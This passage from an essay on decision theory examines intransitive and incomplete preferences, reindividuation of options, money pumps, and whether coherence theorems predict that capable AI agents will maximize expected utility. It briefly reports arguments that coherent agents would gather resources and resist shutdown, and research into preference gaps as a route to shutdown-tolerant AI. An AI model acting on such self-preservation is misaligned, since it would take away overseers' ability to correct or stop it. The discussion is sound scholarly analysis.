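The usual example is Maurice, a character invented by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice can visit Rome, go mountaineering or stay at home. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because visiting Rome is a cultured thing to do. These preferences form a cycle, yet Maurice can explain each of them and doesn't seem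 irrational.

The usual remedy, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, goes on to criticize, is to split "home" into two options. Maurice then has four options, which he ranks from best to worst:

1. home, with no mountains on offer
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down the mountains

This ranking has no cycle. Philosophers call the manoeuvre reindividuation, because it changes what counts as one option.

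The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey's formula for the value of an option helps to explain how the cycle arose. On his theory, the value of staying at home is an average of the values of the different ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities:

V(home) = P(cowardly)·V(home, cowardly) + P(not cowardly)·V(home, not cowardly)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four options in the list are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to Maurice. If Rome is the only alternative, staying at home can't be cowardly, so it is worth 4 and he prefers it to Rome. If mountaineering is the only alternative, staying at home is cowardly, so it is worth 1 and he prefers mountaineering. Maurice cares about the same things in both cases and has only learned which kind of staying at home is available.

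The longer list also lets us predict Maurice's choice when all three options are available. He can then stay at home only by turning down the mountains, which puts home last, so he should go to Rome. In the original cycle, none of the three options was best.

### Splitting without limit

Maurice's explanation makes the split look reasonable, but options can be split in the same way without one. Filipović describes an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative and likes it when Renault is. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different options, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

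The purchasing agent can use the same defence. It ranks "A instead of B" first, then B, then C, then "A instead of C". In fact, anyone can remove every possible cycle of pairwise choices by splitting all the options according to what they are compared with. The agent's three comparisons then involve six options:

| Comparison | Picked, with utility 1 | Rejected, with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A instead of B | B instead of A |
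| B and C | B instead of C | C instead of B |
| A and C | C instead of A | A instead of C |

No option appears in more than one comparison, so the preferences can't form a chain or a cycle. Assigning 1 to each option the agent picked and 0 to each it rejected represents these preferences, and the same method would work whichever supplier the agent had picked in each row.

### Broome's dilemma

Broome uses this result against moderate Humeans, who hold that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. He gives the argument in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In steps, it runs:

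1. If every way of splitting options is allowed, no pattern of choices violates transitivity.
2. So anyone who wants transitivity to exclude something must disallow some splits.
3. To disallow a split, one must say that a preference between the two halves would be irrational.
4. A Humean can't call any single preference irrational.
5. So a Humean must allow every split, and transitivity excludes nothing.

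A moderate Humean who accepts line 5 becomes an extreme Humean, at least about preferences between things people can actually choose between. If she rejects line 4 instead, she is no longer a Humean.

Broome considers two ways of disallowing a split. The first counts two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. On this principle, if cowardice is nothing to worry about, Maurice has only one option of staying at home, and his preferences form a cycle. The second lets Maurice count two options but requires him to be indifferent between them. Filipović notes that the two are nearly equivalent, because both need what Broome calls a justifier, a difference that makes a preference rational. For Broome, a difference is a justifier if it affects how good the outcome is. Maurice has one if staying at home really would be cowardly.

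The other constraint that moderate Humeans accept, on means and ends, has a similar gap. As *Can a Humean be moderate?* states it, someone with no intrinsic preference between two actions is irrational to prefer one if they prefer the result of the other. A buyer who knowingly chose the worse way of getting his cases could always say that he liked doing it that way. If a Humean must accept every such claim, this constraint excludes nothing either.

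Broome's solution needs an account of which differences are justifiers, and Filipović doubts that he can give one without arguing in a circle. In a variation on the example, Maurice prefers mountaineering to home because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing that after turning down real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse. But to decide that, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice is right to treat the two ways of staying at home differently. And if feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen is not one.

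This objection doesn't help moderate Humeans. If nobody can say which differences matter, Broome lacks a complete alternative to their position, but he can still argue that it fails.

### Whether the theory has to judge descriptions

Mamou replies on behalf of moderate Humeans in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017). Mamou argues that theorists applying decision theory to a choice must first assume that their description of it includes everything that matters to the agent. In a textbook example about bets on the colour of a ball, they assume that the bettor cares about the money and doesn't find red balls prettier than black ones. They can then use the theory to test whether the preferences are consistent under that description, but not to test the description itself.

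On this view, Maurice can't use both lists of options. If the short list includes everything he cares about, his preferences are intransitive and he is irrational, but if he needs the longer one, he is not. Either way, decision theory settles whether he is rational, so Mamou concludes that the transitivity requirement isn't empty. Deciding which list is correct requires a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out.

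The same reply applies to agents that value one thing differently under two descriptions. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people are asked to imagine a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. Most prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But if the first programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, most prefer the gamble. Mamou points out that we can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome for them. That assumption seems right to me, since few of them would say on reflection that they cared about the wording. But it is an assumption about what they care about, and it doesn't follow from any consistency axiom.

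Filipović replies that Mamou has only moved the problem. Herb finds it highly relevant which shares are offered alongside Fiat, so a description that includes everything relevant to him will list buying Fiat as two different options, and his preferences will count as consistent. A theory of representation could rule out this description only on grounds other than what matters to Herb, and Humeans reject that kind of judgement. Mamou concedes that someone might still refute Humeanism in the theory of representation.

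### What the agent responds to

Mamou's reply suggests a way out for the Humean. Whether something matters to an agent is a question of fact. So to reject a split, the Humean may only need to say that the agent has no preference between the two halves, and may not need to say that such a preference would be irrational.

Mamou and Filipović both discuss a test of this kind that the philosopher James Dreier proposed in 1996. Dreier would ask Maurice about pairs of options that nobody could offer him. For example, Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, with no mountains on offer", because if he could go mountaineering, there would be mountains on offer. But he can imagine staying at home without cowardice and say whether he would like that more than climbing. Under his new ranking, he must like it more, because he puts it above Rome and Rome above mountaineering. If he doesn't,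 his preferences form a cycle even after the split.

The purchasing agent fails this test. According to its redescribed ranking, it prefers "A instead of B" to B and B to C, so it should prefer "A instead of B" to C. But its rule uses only prices and delivery records, and A charges 104 dollars a pallet whatever else is on offer. C is four dollars cheaper, so the agent picks C, and the cycle returns. The agent treats A differently in different comparisons only because the price gap changes, not because it values having A instead of B more than having A instead of C.

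Another agent could have the same order log and pass the test. Suppose the manufacturer's finance office queries any order that costs at least three dollars a pallet more than another quote in hand. This agent ranks suppliers by punctuality but will accept a less punctual one to avoid a query. It picks A over B and B over C because the office would query neither order, and C over A because the office would query an order from A. Its ranking is A without a query, then B, then C, then A with a query.

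The manufacturer can tell the two agents apart by suspending the queries for a day. The second agent will then pick A over C, while the original agent will still pick C. When the queries resume and all three quotes are available, the second agent will order from B, because A would lead to a query and B would not. These differences don't depend on whether it is sensible to want to avoid queries.

So line 3 of Broome's argument is too strong. The Humean can reject the split for the original agent and accept it for the other agent without calling any preference irrational. Broome is still right that the order log alone is never enough to prove a violation. A defender could say that the original agent cares about "A on a day without queries, instead of C", and no further orders would rule that out. But an auditor who can read the agent's rule has evidence besides the orders.

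Mamou objects that Dreier's test fails people who should pass. A woman called Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but for a different reason. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she prefers Rome to the mountains. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She wouldn't prefer "home, instead of Rome" to skiing, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. The obvious reply is to split Rome into two options instead of splitting home. She can then rank "Rome, instead of the mountains" first and "Rome, instead of home" last, and answer Dreier's questions about those. Mamou anticipates a broader test like this and complains that people would have to check many imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. But the difficulty of checking whether someone's preferences are transitive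 doesn't seem to affect whether they are.

Filipović has the opposite worry, that the test is too lenient. Herb could have all the imaginary preferences it requires, and his investments would look no less circular. But the example relies on two conflicting descriptions of Herb. If his only objective is a higher return, as Filipović says, he doesn't care for its own sake which shares he could have had instead, and the split misdescribes him. If he really hates owning Fiat shares that he could have exchanged for Volkswagen, a higher return isn't his only objective. A Humean has to accept this second Herb, however strange his hatred. Her version of transitivity still rules out some preferences, but it is weak because it excuses anyone whose odd concerns are genuine.

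### The broker after the split

An agent can be money-pumped even when the split is genuine. Filipović describes Maurice paying to exchange mountaineering for Rome, and then paying again to exchange Rome for home. Someone then offers him a place on a climbing trip. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time to go mountaineering, the option he started with.

Broome denies that this counts against Maurice. Once the climbing trip is on offer, Maurice no longer has the quiet stay at home that he paid for. Broome compares the offer to stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him, which rationality can't prevent. Filipović answers that the exploiter used no secret knowledge or unfair advantage. If the purpose of having transitive preferences is to protect people from such trades, transitivity among finely described options doesn't serve it.

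I think Broome is right that Maurice loses something when the invitation arrives. But Filipović is right that a defender of transitivity can't describe options finely to excuse Maurice and also cite money pumps as the reason to obey the axiom. A money pump requires options that can be traded, such as contracts and tickets, and nobody can sell "home, with no mountains on offer" to someone who has just heard about the mountains.

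Filipović therefore recommends that we stop splitting options this way and count something as an outcome only if people can choose and exchange it whatever the alternatives are. A stolen hundred dollars can still be a different outcome from a hundred dollars received as a gift, because that difference doesn't depend on what else was on offer. On this view, Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and Filipović concludes that transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) also argues that transitivity constrains rational preferences only in some cases.

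This defence differs from the claim that the agent has been misdescribed. Here the agent's preferences do form a cycle, and the question is whether that cycle is reasonable. Maurice has a good argument that his is, because one of his concerns arises only when he compares home with the mountains. But the purchasing agent has the same two concerns in every comparison, and its cycle comes from the sudden change in its rule at three dollars.

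### The case from interpretation

Davidson offers a more general reason to suspect that any reported cycle of preferences is a misdescription. He held that we can't find out what people believe and want without assuming that their attitudes largely fit together. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. The American philosopher David Lewis held a similar view.

One order placed with A doesn't show what the purchasing agent wants. It might want punctual deliveries and believe that A is punctual, or it might want to spend as much as possible and believe that A is expensive. To choose between these explanations, an interpreter looks at many orders and tries to find beliefs and preferences that make sense of them together. Thoma (2021) describes a reading of expected utility theory on which it refines this everyday practice. We might say that someone drank from a mug because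 she wanted coffee and thought there was coffee in it. On this reading, the theory gives the same explanation in terms of probabilities and preferences.

If an agent's choices had no pattern, we would have no grounds for saying that it preferred anything. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that an agent with preferences must be mostly coherent. The purchasing agent meets this condition, since it always ranks suppliers by punctuality when their prices are all within three dollars of each other, and by price when any two prices differ by more than that. These steady preferences are good evidence that it wants cheap and punctual deliveries, and they let us identify the cycle as an exception. An interpreter who insisted on removing every exception would have to ignore some of the evidence.

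Piper argues that charitable interpretation, used without restraint, can explain away any violation of transitivity. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of her first volume, she describes a man, Cyril, who ranks F over G, then G over H, and then H over F. A charitable interpreter can say that Cyril changed his mind before the last comparison, and that he now prefers H to G and G to F. On this reading, his preferences are transitive at every moment. The interpreter can say the same about anyone, and can even treat a momentary lapse of attention as a brief change of mind.

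The psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed this problem in 1954. He said that experimenters must assume that people's tastes stay constant during an experiment, because otherwise no experiment on choice would mean anything. Piper objects that if the theory would be empty without this assumption, that may be a reason to claim that the theory explains less.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes treated a preference as a disposition to choose, and a person's actual choices as evidence of it. On their view, a cycle in those choices is evidence of irrational preferences, unless it turns out that the person changed his mind. Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this doesn't help, because someone who changes his mind after every choice has a series of rankings that are each rational for a moment.

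Her reply works if the choices are the only evidence, but there may be other reasons to doubt that anyone changed their mind. In Piper's own example, Amos ranks honesty above being entertaining, being entertaining above tact, and tact above honesty. To count him as rational, we would have to suppose that he changes his deepest values easily. It is more believable that his preferences form a cycle.

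The change-of-mind hypothesis is easier to check in software. Three copies of the purchasing agent, started from the same saved state, will together produce the cycle, even though no copy has an earlier choice to change its mind about. Piper also limits her charge of emptiness to people who rank options by a single criterion. She accepts that Tversky identified genuinely intransitive behaviour in people who use several criteria, as the purchasing agent does. Tversky admitted, however, that without repeated trials one can always attribute such behaviour to a change of taste.

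### Utility over whole histories

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has raised the problem of emptiness in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. He starts from others' earlier observation that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other. The research project AI Impacts restates this observation in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*.

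Such a function is easy to construct. Let h be a complete history, meaning everything that the agent observes and does from beginning to end. Then define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the agent would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent is certain to get a utility of 1 by behaving as it does, and 1 is the maximum, so it maximizes expected utility whatever it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Another example is the purchasing agent, whose best possible history is one in which it exchanges A for C, C for B and B for A, pays the broker $3, and starts again.

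This is the same device as the table of six options. A whole history includes everything the agent turned down, so no description of an outcome could be more detailed. The device also makes the money pump harmless by definition, because the agent likes the series of trades and not just the contract at the end. Sometimes that description is correct. AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger. A passenger who buys a return ticket pays to end up where she started, but she wanted the trip.

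Shah concludes that an agent can count as an expected utility maximizer without being directed at any goal. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. If the outcomes can be whole histories, the axioms exclude no behaviour, so they do not support the charge against the purchasing agent.

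Defenders of the theorems can reply that the axioms do exclude some behaviour once we decide in advance what counts as an outcome. Suppose an outcome consists only of the supplier whose contract the agent holds and the number of dollars it has paid the broker. If u assigns a utility to each outcome, the three swaps require

u(C, 1) > u(A, 0), u(B, 2) > u(C, 1) and u(A, 3) > u(B, 2),

which together imply that u(A, 3) > u(A, 0). This isn't yet a contradiction, because the agent might enjoy paying brokers. But if someone asks it for $3 and offers nothing in return, it refuses, which requires u(A, 0) > u(A, 3). No function satisfies both conditions, so the agent isn't maximizing any utility function over these outcomes.

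We can write down Shah's function for the purchasing agent only if we already know what the agent would do in every situation, so the function can't predict anything new. If we instead fix the outcomes first, we can work out the agent's utilities from some of its choices and then check whether its other choices agree with them.

Fixing the outcomes in advance still requires deciding which differences count. The manufacturer can decide this by what he wants from the agent. He is paying for cheap, punctual deliveries, so he can ignore any difference that doesn't affect the price or the delivery, without claiming that it would be irrational to care about other things. The agent's preferences are then incoherent by his standard. To say that they are incoherent by the agent's own standard, he needs evidence that the agent doesn't care about other things either. The agent's rule provides that evidence,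 because it uses only prices and delivery records. If he couldn't read the rule, he would have to vary the alternatives, as he did when he suspended the finance office's queries, and see which changes affected the agent's picks.

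## Whether the theorems show that capable AI agents will be coherent

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that advanced AI systems would have coherent preferences because incoherent ones are wasteful, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea. If they are right, the purchasing agent's cyclic preferences are a weakness of an early system that more capable successors won't have.

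### The argument from dominated strategies

The online encyclopedia Arbital repeats an example of Omohundro's in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. The lesson that many writers draw concerns dominated strategies, which are plans that an agent itself ranks below another plan that was open to it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

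1. An agent that we can't represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI agents won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently capable AI agents as maximizing expected utility.

People who accept this argument often add that such agents will gather resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

The conclusion that capable AI agents will be coherent is a forecast, whereas Gustafsson defends the axioms as requirements of rationality. Anyone who makes this forecast has to show that something will push AI agents towards coherence.

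### What the theorems establish

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody has proved line 1. He accepts that the famous theorems exist but argues that none of them links failing to maximize expected utility with dominated strategies.

| Theorem | Starting point | Result | What line 1 still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known probabilities | They satisfy the four axioms if and only if they fit some expected-utility function. | A link between breaking the axioms and loss |
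| Savage | Preferences over acts that satisfy Savage's axioms, including completeness | They fit some probabilities and some utility function together. | The same link |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions that satisfy a similar list of axioms | They fit some probabilities and some measure of desirability. | The same link |
| Dutch book | Degrees of belief that serve as betting prices | A bookmaker can guarantee a loss if and only if they break the rules of probability. | Any constraint on preferences |
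| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over outcomes, expressed as numbers | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero. | A reason to expect such preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose the purchasing agent doesn't know whether dockers will strike tomorrow, and it can choose among three policies with these utilities:

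| Policy | Strike | No strike |
|---|---|---|
| Order by rail | 10 | 0 |
| Order by sea | 0 | 10 |
| Split the order | 4 | 4 |

A fair coin flip between rail and sea has an expected utility of 5 whether or not the dockers strike, so it dominates splitting the order. Splitting is also not the best option at any probability of a strike. If that probability is p, rail is worth 10p and sea is worth 10(1−p), and the larger of the two is always at least 5. If splitting were worth 6 in both cases, no policy would dominate it, and it would maximize expected utility for any p from 0.4 to 0.6.

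So an agent that avoids dominated policies acts as if it had probabilities and maximized expected utility. But to compare the policies, we first needed a utility for every outcome. If the agent has a preferential gap between two outcomes, no single set of numbers represents its preferences, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Critics reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Yudkowsky uses the term for any theorem showing that an agent must be consistent in some way to avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour. Thornley answers that, however we specify the behaviour and the consistency, either nobody has proved the theorem or it doesn't support the forecast. One of his critics sees no problem with that, because a theorem can be called a coherence theorem without supporting the arguments people base on it. The critic is right about the name, but the forecast still needs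 a theorem that establishes all four axioms.

Another critic offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for every swap and never pays a positive total over a round trip of swaps. If it would pay to exchange C for B and B for A, it must demand payment to exchange A for C, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepts the theorem but notes that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes that the agent has a price for every swap, which may not be true of an agent with a gap in its preferences. He finds a similar oversight in Omohundro's original argument, where Omohundro overlooks completeness and so mistakes the absence of cycles for transitivity.

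*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that the economist Robert Aumann argued in 1962, long before this debate, that rationality doesn't require completeness. An agent can also choose without ranking every option against every other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a two-stage procedure that seems to explain much human behaviour, in which people discard any option they rank below another, then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness.

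### A loss without a cycle

Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. The purchasing agent has a gap between D, which is cheap, and E, which has a clean labour record. Let D− be D's contract after the agent has paid a broker $1. The agent prefers D to D−, but $1 is too little to close the gap, so the agent has no preference between D− and E either.

The agent starts with D. The broker offers to exchange D for E, and then E for D−. The agent may accept both offers, since it doesn't prefer what it gives up. It ends up with D−, although it could have kept D. An agent indifferent between D and E would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer E to D−.

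In the pump against cycles, the agent prefers to make every swap. Here its preferences permit the swaps but don't require them, so Gustafsson calls the pump "non-forcing". *Money-Pump Arguments* concedes that such pumps make poor exploitation schemes. The agent might keep E, and the broker would then have exchanged one contract for another without earning a fee.

Thornley proposes that the agent can prevent the loss by never taking an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent turned down D, so it must refuse D−. Refusing D− doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer D− to E.

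He shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent ranks it below X, so the agent has to take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it ranks Z below Y. But then it also ranks Z below X, so both remaining options are worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

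Whether an agent with preference gaps avoids losses can depend on whether it knows about later offers. The buyer discussed earlier prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. When offered A or C, he takes C. He then pays a cent to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A, ending up with A but two cents poorer. If he had known about the later offers, he would have taken A at the start. If he didn't know, Thornley's rule can prevent this loss only by making him keep C even though he prefers B. His strict preferences are also intransitive, so the proof doesn't cover him. Thornley has since become less convinced that forecasts about advanced AI should assume knowledge of future trades. This is a significant concession because traders rarely know in advance what they will be offered.

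### Whether past choices can count

Gustafsson's case for completeness conflicts with Thornley's rule because the rule makes choices depend on options the agent has already turned down. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Under this principle, once the agent holds E and can no longer get D, having turned D down gives it no reason to refuse D−.

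He also assumes that if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are in order, at least one choice in the series is irrational. His reason is that people can only make choices one at a time, so a rule against the whole series couldn't guide anyone unless it also ruled out at least one of the choices. The case for completeness depends on other assumptions too, including that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if the gap between D and E survives a slight worsening of D, it also survives some slight worsening of E.

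Separability is disputable as a claim about rationality, but it is much less plausible as a prediction of how agents will behave, because a developer can easily give the purchasing agent a list of the contracts it has turned down. The agent may then consult the list whether or not it ought to. Thornley's rule is also less demanding than resolute choice. A resolute agent may have to refuse a swap it prefers, but an agent following Thornley's rule never has to, given the foresight and transitivity he assumes.

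Gustafsson's arguments against cycles, including cycles with some indifference, don't rely on completeness. His argument for a weak form of independence doesn't either. This form forbids preferring X to Y while also preferring a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. If his other assumptions hold, a capable agent would have reason to give up the cycle among A, B and C, but it could leave D and E unranked. Its preferences would still not satisfy expected utility theory.

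### Petersen's choice rule

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell defend line 1 in *Why Not Subagents*, where they conclude that an agent with no dominated strategy must be maximizing utility. An agent with gaps can work like a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and a veto. Suppose one member of the purchasing agent's committee cares about price and another about labour standards. The agent holds D, and the broker will swap D for E and then E for D+, which is D with a dollar off. The member who cares about price vetoes the swap for E, so the agent misses D+. Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell considered only this short-sighted veto rule.

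*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) offers a different rule and proves that it works. At each step, the agent lists the plans still open to it. It discards any plan it ranks below another, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It then discards any remaining plan that, at an earlier step, it ranked below another plan open to it then. It may follow any plan that is left. In the pump with D and E, the plan to end with D− survives the comparison with E, but the agent discards it at the last stage because it earlier ranked that plan below keeping D.

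An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain that it could have foreseen, provided its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Petersen shows this for agents that reconsider their plans at every step, agents that predict their own later choices, and agents that commit to a plan. For agents that predict their own choices, it holds even if the probability of an event depends on what they intend to do afterwards. The result therefore applies to the purchasing agent's gap between D and E but not to its cycle among A, B and C.

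Wentworth objects that once such an agent has settled on a plan, it will act as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay.

We can test this with further choices. If someone offers the purchasing agent D, D+ and E, it may take D+ or E but never D. A utility function that gives D+ and E the same value, and D a lower one, fits this behaviour. Suppose we replace D with E+, a slightly better contract with E. Under the utility function, E+ has a higher value than E and therefore than D+, so the agent will always take E+. But the agent may still take D+, since it has a gap between the two suppliers, so a complete ranking that fits an agent's past choices can still mispredict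 the next one.

Petersen also considers offers the agent never imagined. Suppose the agent can compare any two contracts with the same supplier but can't compare supplier D's contracts with supplier E's. Unexpected offers may narrow its choice, but it can always remain free to choose between the best contract from D and the best from E.

This doesn't fully answer Wentworth. When D+ is available only by way of E, an agent following Petersen's rule must give up D, although it doesn't prefer E to D. It can still finish with either E or D+, so in that sense the gap remains. Wentworth cares about the intermediate steps because some researchers hope to use gaps to build AI systems that won't interfere with their own shutdown. A system with no preference between two outcomes might still move from one to the other to get something it does prefer.

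Gaps can also have a drawback that doesn't involve trading. Suppose D scores 4 for price and 0 for labour standards, E scores 0 and 4, and another supplier, G, scores 1 on both. The agent prefers one option to another if and only if its average score is higher on both counts, so it doesn't prefer D or E to G. But a fair coin flip between D and E averages 2 on both counts, so the agent prefers the flip to G even though it prefers neither possible result to G.

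This breaks a principle that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls Negative Dominance, which is that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, this principle conflicts with independence. It proposes giving up independence and allowing incomplete preferences. An agent that accepts the flip may be unreasonable, but nobody has taken money from it, so the argument from dominated strategies gives no reason to expect it to change.

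### From avoiding exploitation to predictable behaviour

The philosopher Adam Bales raises a problem besides completeness. He argues that we can't derive a useful prediction about what capable agents will do from the claim that they avoid exploitation.

He points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a fixed fee to remove any risk of some outcome, however small. If the purchasing agent refuses any chance of toxic packaging, it might pay a dollar to remove a one-in-a-million risk and another dollar to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be poor value, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. A forecaster could drop continuity, but the weaker theory that remains would exclude less behaviour.

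Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid every possible money pump. Developers and competition will put great pressure on AI systems to perform well, but company boards face pressure too, and many of them vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because the cycles rarely cost them much or because voting has other advantages.

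Anyone able and willing to exploit the cycle in the purchasing agent's preferences could probably also cheat it in other ways, such as by falsifying delivery records. Coherent preferences wouldn't protect it from that, so a developer might do better to spend a month on fraud detection than on removing cycles.

An incoherent agent may have a reason not to make its successor coherent. Suppose the purchasing agent helps to train a replacement that prefers A to C. The replacement will pay to exchange C for A. The present agent considers that exchange a loss, because it prefers C to A.

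Even if an agent did maximize expected utility, that alone would tell us little, because any behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's point about whole histories shows. Bales concludes that we need independent evidence about what AI agents are likely to value, perhaps from studying present training methods. He thinks the argument supports a weaker forecast, that pressure will push AI agents closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that they often face and that carry a real danger of exploitation.

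Computing power also limits how coherent an agent can be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) cites Modibo Camara's result that, for many utility functions, no agent can work out in a reasonable amount of time choices that satisfy the axioms. Suppose the purchasing agent can order from any combination of thirty suppliers. Thirty separate decisions are enough if each supplier's value doesn't depend on the others, but if the values interact in complicated ways, the agent may have to search more than a billion combinations.

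An agent in this position can either approximate the best choice and sometimes violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms by using a simpler ranking, such as price alone, and stop trying to approximate what it originally wanted. More computing power moves the limit but doesn't remove the trade-off. A highly capable agent might therefore be less coherent than a simple one, because it is trying to do something harder.

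### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a forecast much like Bales's weaker one. She agrees that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. An incoherent agent and its makers may each have an incentive to reform it, and coherent rivals may outcompete it.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then switches to a $6 one that allows only evening use. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the program wants only for its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these two aims differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards, even though some utility function fits its purchases.

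Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep most of its aims. An agent that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes demands fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to come to value the exact sequence of trades it has been making. She therefore thinks more coherent agents will usually pursue recognizable goals more effectively.

She is cautious about how strong this pressure is, since humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. She is also unsure whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. Bales's example of the successor raises the same doubt. The makers' incentive is clearer. The manufacturer pays the broker's fees, so he has a reason to remove the cycle even if the purchasing agent doesn't.

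*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by Wentworth and Lorell, shows how incoherence can matter without brokers or fees. They imagine an agent that moves between states. Its current state and action completely determine the next state, and only the final state has value. They prove that if a policy's choices conflict in a way that connects all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if those states are equally valuable.

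Suppose the purchasing agent can switch from any supplier to any other each day, and only the contract it holds on the last day matters. If it always keeps its current contract, it stays with A when it could switch to B, and stays with B when it could switch to A. This policy can be optimal only if A and B have equal value and, by the same reasoning, C has that value too.

The agent's cyclic rule gives a similar result. Suppose that on the last day the agent can swap A only for C, C only for B, and B only for A, and that it makes whichever swap is available. For this to be optimal, C must be worth at least as much as A, B at least as much as C, and A at least as much as B. All three must therefore be worth the same to the agent, so it gains nothing by swapping.

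The result depends on giving no value to the earlier steps, because otherwise a function like Shah's would make any policy optimal. Wentworth and Lorell therefore think coherence matters most for agents that pursue distant goals. They expect the result to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal, but they say the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its present state, as most real agents are.

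The theorem also assumes a number for each final state, so it assumes completeness, like the complete class theorem. An agent with gaps between all three suppliers could keep whatever contract it had and never end up with something it ranked below an available alternative. Its policy wouldn't maximize any interesting utility function, but the agent wouldn't be wasteful by its own standards.

One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complains that people move too easily from "we can represent this agent as a utility maximizer" to "this agent works like one inside". The frightening predictions about AI seem to depend on the second claim, or at least on the agent having a utility function over things such as money and computing power. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce either kind of agent.

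Suppose the weaker forecast comes true, and in ten years no purchasing agent on the market has a preference cycle. Probably buyers will have abandoned the agents that lost money to brokers, or developers will have corrected them. Buyers would also abandon agents that lost them money by being slow, but slowness isn't a contradiction. The disappearance of cycles would show that they cost buyers money or were easy to remove, not that an agent with a cycle had contradicted itself.

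## Experiments on the consistency of language models' preferences

The forecast that AI agents will become more coherent does not establish how coherent they are now. Anyone can confirm the purchasing agent's cycle by reading its rule, but nobody can read a language model's preferences this way, so researchers ask the model to choose between two options at a time and look for patterns in thousands of answers.

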